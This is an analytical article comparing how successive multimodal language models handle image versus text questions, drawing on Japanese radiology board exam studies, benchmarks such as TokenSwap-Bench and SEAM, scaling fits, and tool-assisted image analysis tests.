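The 2022 exam may have entered the training data of newer models, so they might do better partly through memorization. In *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*, a follow-up from Payne's group, Young, Paloka and colleagues tested for this by rewriting 63 of the image questions while keeping the original images. Accuracy was 49.2% on the rewritten questions and 56.1% on the originals.

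The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Young and colleagues conclude that memory may have played a limited role. But with so few questions, a 7-point advantage from memory would usually go undetected, and that is more than the text-image gap narrowed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1.

### Higher image scores without more help from the images

A model's score on image questions can rise because it reads images better or because it has become better at inferring the answer from the text. Scores on the American exam can't separate these causes, but a series of studies in Japan did so by testing models on image questions from the country's radiology board exam with and without the images. Candidates need at least five years of radiology training to take the exam. Only members of the Japan Radiological Society can access the questions, which makes it less likely that the models were trained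 on them.

The series began in 2024, when *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo* reported 45% accuracy with images and 41% without, on 139 questions. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* expanded the set to 233 questions and tested eight models. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) then added 94 questions from the 2025 exam and tested three models released in November 2025.

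On all 327 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% without images and 85.3% with them. GPT-5.1 went from 71.6% to 74.6%, which wasn't a significant gain. Miki and colleagues also give separate results for the 94 new questions, so subtracting those leaves each model's score on the 233 questions that the older models had answered:

| Model | Right without images | Right with images | Gain from images |
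|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 102 (43.8%) | 97 (41.6%) | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 113 (48.5%) | 121 (51.9%) | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 161 (69.1%) | 169 (72.5%) | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 132 (56.7%) | 127 (54.5%) | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 154 (66.1%) | 176 (75.5%) | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 137 (58.8%) | 162 (69.5%) | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 171 (73.4%) | 196 (84.1%) | 25 |

GPT-5.1 answered 48 more image questions correctly than GPT-4o, an improvement of 21 points, and also 48 more without the images. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34 more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both conditions. The whole improvement within each pair on these questions could have come from better medical knowledge and better use of the questions' wording.

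Anthropic's models are the exception. With the images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower, but Claude Opus 4.5 answered 22 more questions correctly. Opus is a larger class of model than Sonnet, so this isn't a pure comparison of old and new.

Here too, the comparison depends on whether the gain is measured in questions or as a share of errors. Adding the images helped each model answer 25 more questions correctly. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors by 26%, from 96 to 71, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%, from 62 to 37. The questions Gemini 3 Pro missed without the images were presumably harder, and getting 25 of them right may have required better vision.

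Some evidence that doesn't depend on the final answer also points to better vision. Two radiologists rated how well each model described the images in the 2025 exam, without knowing which model wrote each description. They gave low ratings to 35 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94 answers and 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5.1 had 34 low ratings, and in three of those answers it made no apparent attempt to interpret the images. The ratings don't prove that vision improved, because a model can sometimes guess from the patient's history what a scan will show.

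Miki and colleagues also paired each 2025 question with images from another question. Gemini 3 Pro got 83 of the 94 questions right with the correct images, 72 with none and 65 with the wrong ones. Its answers therefore depended on what the images showed. GPT-5.1's scores were much closer together, at 75, 73 and 69.

Even these gains are uncertain. When the researchers ran the 2025 questions five times and took the most common answer to each, Gemini 3 Pro's gain from images fell from 11 questions to 5, while GPT-5.1's rose from 2 to 6. This reversed which of the two models gained more from images.

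### Other tests that successive models have taken

Two of the matched-pair tests include both GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model. The later model had a much smaller gap than GPT-4o in Hua and colleagues' TokenSwap-Bench results, where pictures replace some of the words, but a slightly larger one in SEAM, which uses specialized notations and diagrams.

| Test | Models | Text errors | Image errors | Gap (points) |
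|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSwap-Bench | GPT-4o → GPT-5.2 | 8.7% → 2.8% | 30.7% → 11.3% | 22.0 → 8.5 |
| SEAM | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 36.5% → 19.6% | 51.8% → 36.8% | 15.3 → 17.2 |

The TokenSwap-Bench results are close to the earlier example of equal progress on both kinds of question. Text errors fell by 68% and image errors by 63%, so the gap shrank by more than half even though the percentage drop was no larger for images than for text. This is still a large practical improvement, because replacing words with pictures now causes far fewer errors.

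SEAM shows that image scores can rise while the gap widens. GPT-5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o on the image versions and 17 points higher on the text versions. Both versions left plenty of room for improvement, so a ceiling on text scores can't have distorted the trend.

Progress depends on what the picture shows. Recent models now recognize ordinary objects well, but sheet music and dense diagrams remain difficult. VISTA-Bench found gaps even on pictures of plain text, from 1.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 11.7 for GPT-5.2.

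### Reasoning models and training compute

Across the 42 models tested on TokenSwap-Bench, the average gap was 10.1 points for reasoning models (about 16 of the 42, inferred from the averages) and 25.5 points for the rest. The 95% margins are 2.2 and 3.7 points respectively, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A difference that large could still have causes other than reasoning. Companies introduced reasoning training at about the same time as better vision encoders, more image data and higher image resolution. Many of the reasoning models are commercial systems from a few companies, while the other group includes old and small open models such as InternVL2-1B. Models from one company share data and design, so 16 models aren't 16 independent tests of reasoning.

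In the two Qwen3-VL pairs, the reasoning versions had gaps only 7.5 and 9.1 points smaller than the ordinary versions, on average a little over half of the 15.4-point difference between the two groups. If the pairs are typical, much of the rest comes from other differences between the models. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would have to train two copies of one model with the same extra data and computing, and include written-out reasoning in the training answers for only one copy.

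On the Japanese exam in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored highest among OpenAI's models. But images helped each of them on 12 questions, compared with 12 for GPT-4.1 and 17 for GPT-4.5, which are not reasoning models. Reasoning seems to have helped mainly with working out answers from the text, although newer medical knowledge could also explain the higher scores.

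#### The effect of more computing

Hua and colleagues also plotted the gap against the amount of computing used to train each model. The fitted line is

gap = constant − 2.8 × log₁₀(training compute)

so a tenfold increase in compute goes with a gap 2.8 points smaller. At that rate, cutting the non-reasoning models' average gap in half would take about 36,000 times as much compute. Nobody should take that as a forecast, but it shows how weak the relationship is.

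The fit is also poor. With an *R*² of 0.253, the line accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the gap across models. Two models trained with similar amounts of compute can have very different gaps.

The calculation covers only open models that had no reasoning training and whose compute is publicly known, which leaves out the best recent models. Hua and colleagues expect the trend to extend to newer frontier models but have no data on them. Total compute also combines larger models, more text and more images, which could affect the gap in different ways. When the same researchers gave Qwen2-VL-7B extra training on typed examples, its gap grew, so additional compute used for text might do little for images or even widen the gap.

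### Simple questions that new models still get wrong

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 very easy prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

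The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related questions. On the main measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across the variants and across repeated runs, which is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time has about an 11% chance of making at least one mistake in four independent attempts.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. Letting models reason for longer improved results on visual questions far less than on text and symbolic ones.

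The 73% figure depends on how many of the prompts test visual perception, so it doesn't measure a text-image gap. If half of the prompts did, the error rate on those prompts would be 2.7 times the rate on the others (0.73 / 0.27). If 73% did, the two rates would be equal. The questions also differ between categories, as in any split comparison.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed it at least once in four tries. If models of that generation were already reliable on simple text questions but not on simple pictures, the filter would have removed more of the text questions. That would help show where models are still weak, but the filter also means the test isn't a fair sample of easy questions.

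The result on reasoning is more useful for explaining the gap. If a model skips steps on a pictured arithmetic problem, reasoning for longer should help, as it did for Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures of GSM8K problems. But a model that sees steam where there is none will usually reason from the wrong count, however long it reasons. The finding suggests that in the best current models, misperception causes more of the remaining errors on simple pictures than skipped steps do.

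### Models that inspect images with code

Some recent tests let models use tools to examine images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools for running code and viewing the results. A model can enlarge part of an image, increase its contrast or measure distances in pixels. Each model attempts every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right.

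On 6 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 59%. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly three times, which lowers some models' scores much more than others. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi scored only 45%.

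One question shows a gel, on which proteins have separated by size, and asks for the approximate molecular weight of the faint spot labelled 22. The correct answer is 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa). Three models approached it differently:

- GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image fourfold, looked at it and answered correctly, without measuring anything.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the positions of the reference bands and calculated the weight at each height in the image. This gave about 48.7 kDa for the spot and 53 kDa for the printed label "22", only 13 pixels higher. It answered correctly.
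- Grok 4.7 viewed 20 versions of the image but answered 50–70 kDa. It seems to have taken the position of the label and its arrow for the position of the spot.

Grok's error shows that even when code converts a height into a weight precisely, the model still has to read the right height from the image. Models that inspected images more didn't reliably score higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about the same.

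Artificial Analysis also covers models without native vision, which can't take images as input. Such a model can still get information about an image by running code that returns pixel values, positions and colours as text. For the gel, it could find the reference bands as dark peaks in a list of brightness values down one column of pixels, and so would be solving a text problem about an image.

Tool use complicates comparisons over time. A model with tools might close much of its text-image gap without any improvement in its vision encoder, much as Qwen3-VL-8B recovered its lost accuracy by transcribing a picture first. This makes no difference to a user, but a study of whether models' vision has improved would need to test old and new models both with and without the same tools. VIALS-AA scores also have no text counterpart, so they measure performance on images, not the gap.

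### Whether integration has improved

None of the rising image scores shows by itself that models have become better at combining images with text. The same Japanese exam case illustrates what combining them might look like and why a score can fail to reflect it.

A woman in her 30s, 13 weeks pregnant, has a suspected ovarian tumour. Her scans show a cyst with a lump on its inner wall, which suggests cancer. The correct diagnosis is an endometriotic cyst, a benign growth that pregnancy can make look malignant. A doctor therefore has to consider both the lump's appearance and the pregnancy.

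All four models that Miki and colleagues tested chose the right diagnosis, whereas two of five newly certified radiologists didn't. But the models used the evidence very differently in their explanations. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't mention the lump, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the lump but didn't assess its features properly. Only Gemini 3 Pro connected the lump's smooth edge and its appearance on another type of scan with the pregnancy, and concluded that cancer was unlikely.

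One well-explained case can't establish a trend, and a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Scores could provide better evidence if researchers gave successive models each question in the four forms that Madaan and colleagues used: intact, with the wrong image, with the wrong question, and with both wrong. The Japanese study used only the first two. Gemini 3 Pro answered 18 more questions correctly with the right image than with the wrong one, but that difference combines what the right image contributes by itself, what it contributes only together with the text, and any harm from a misleading image.
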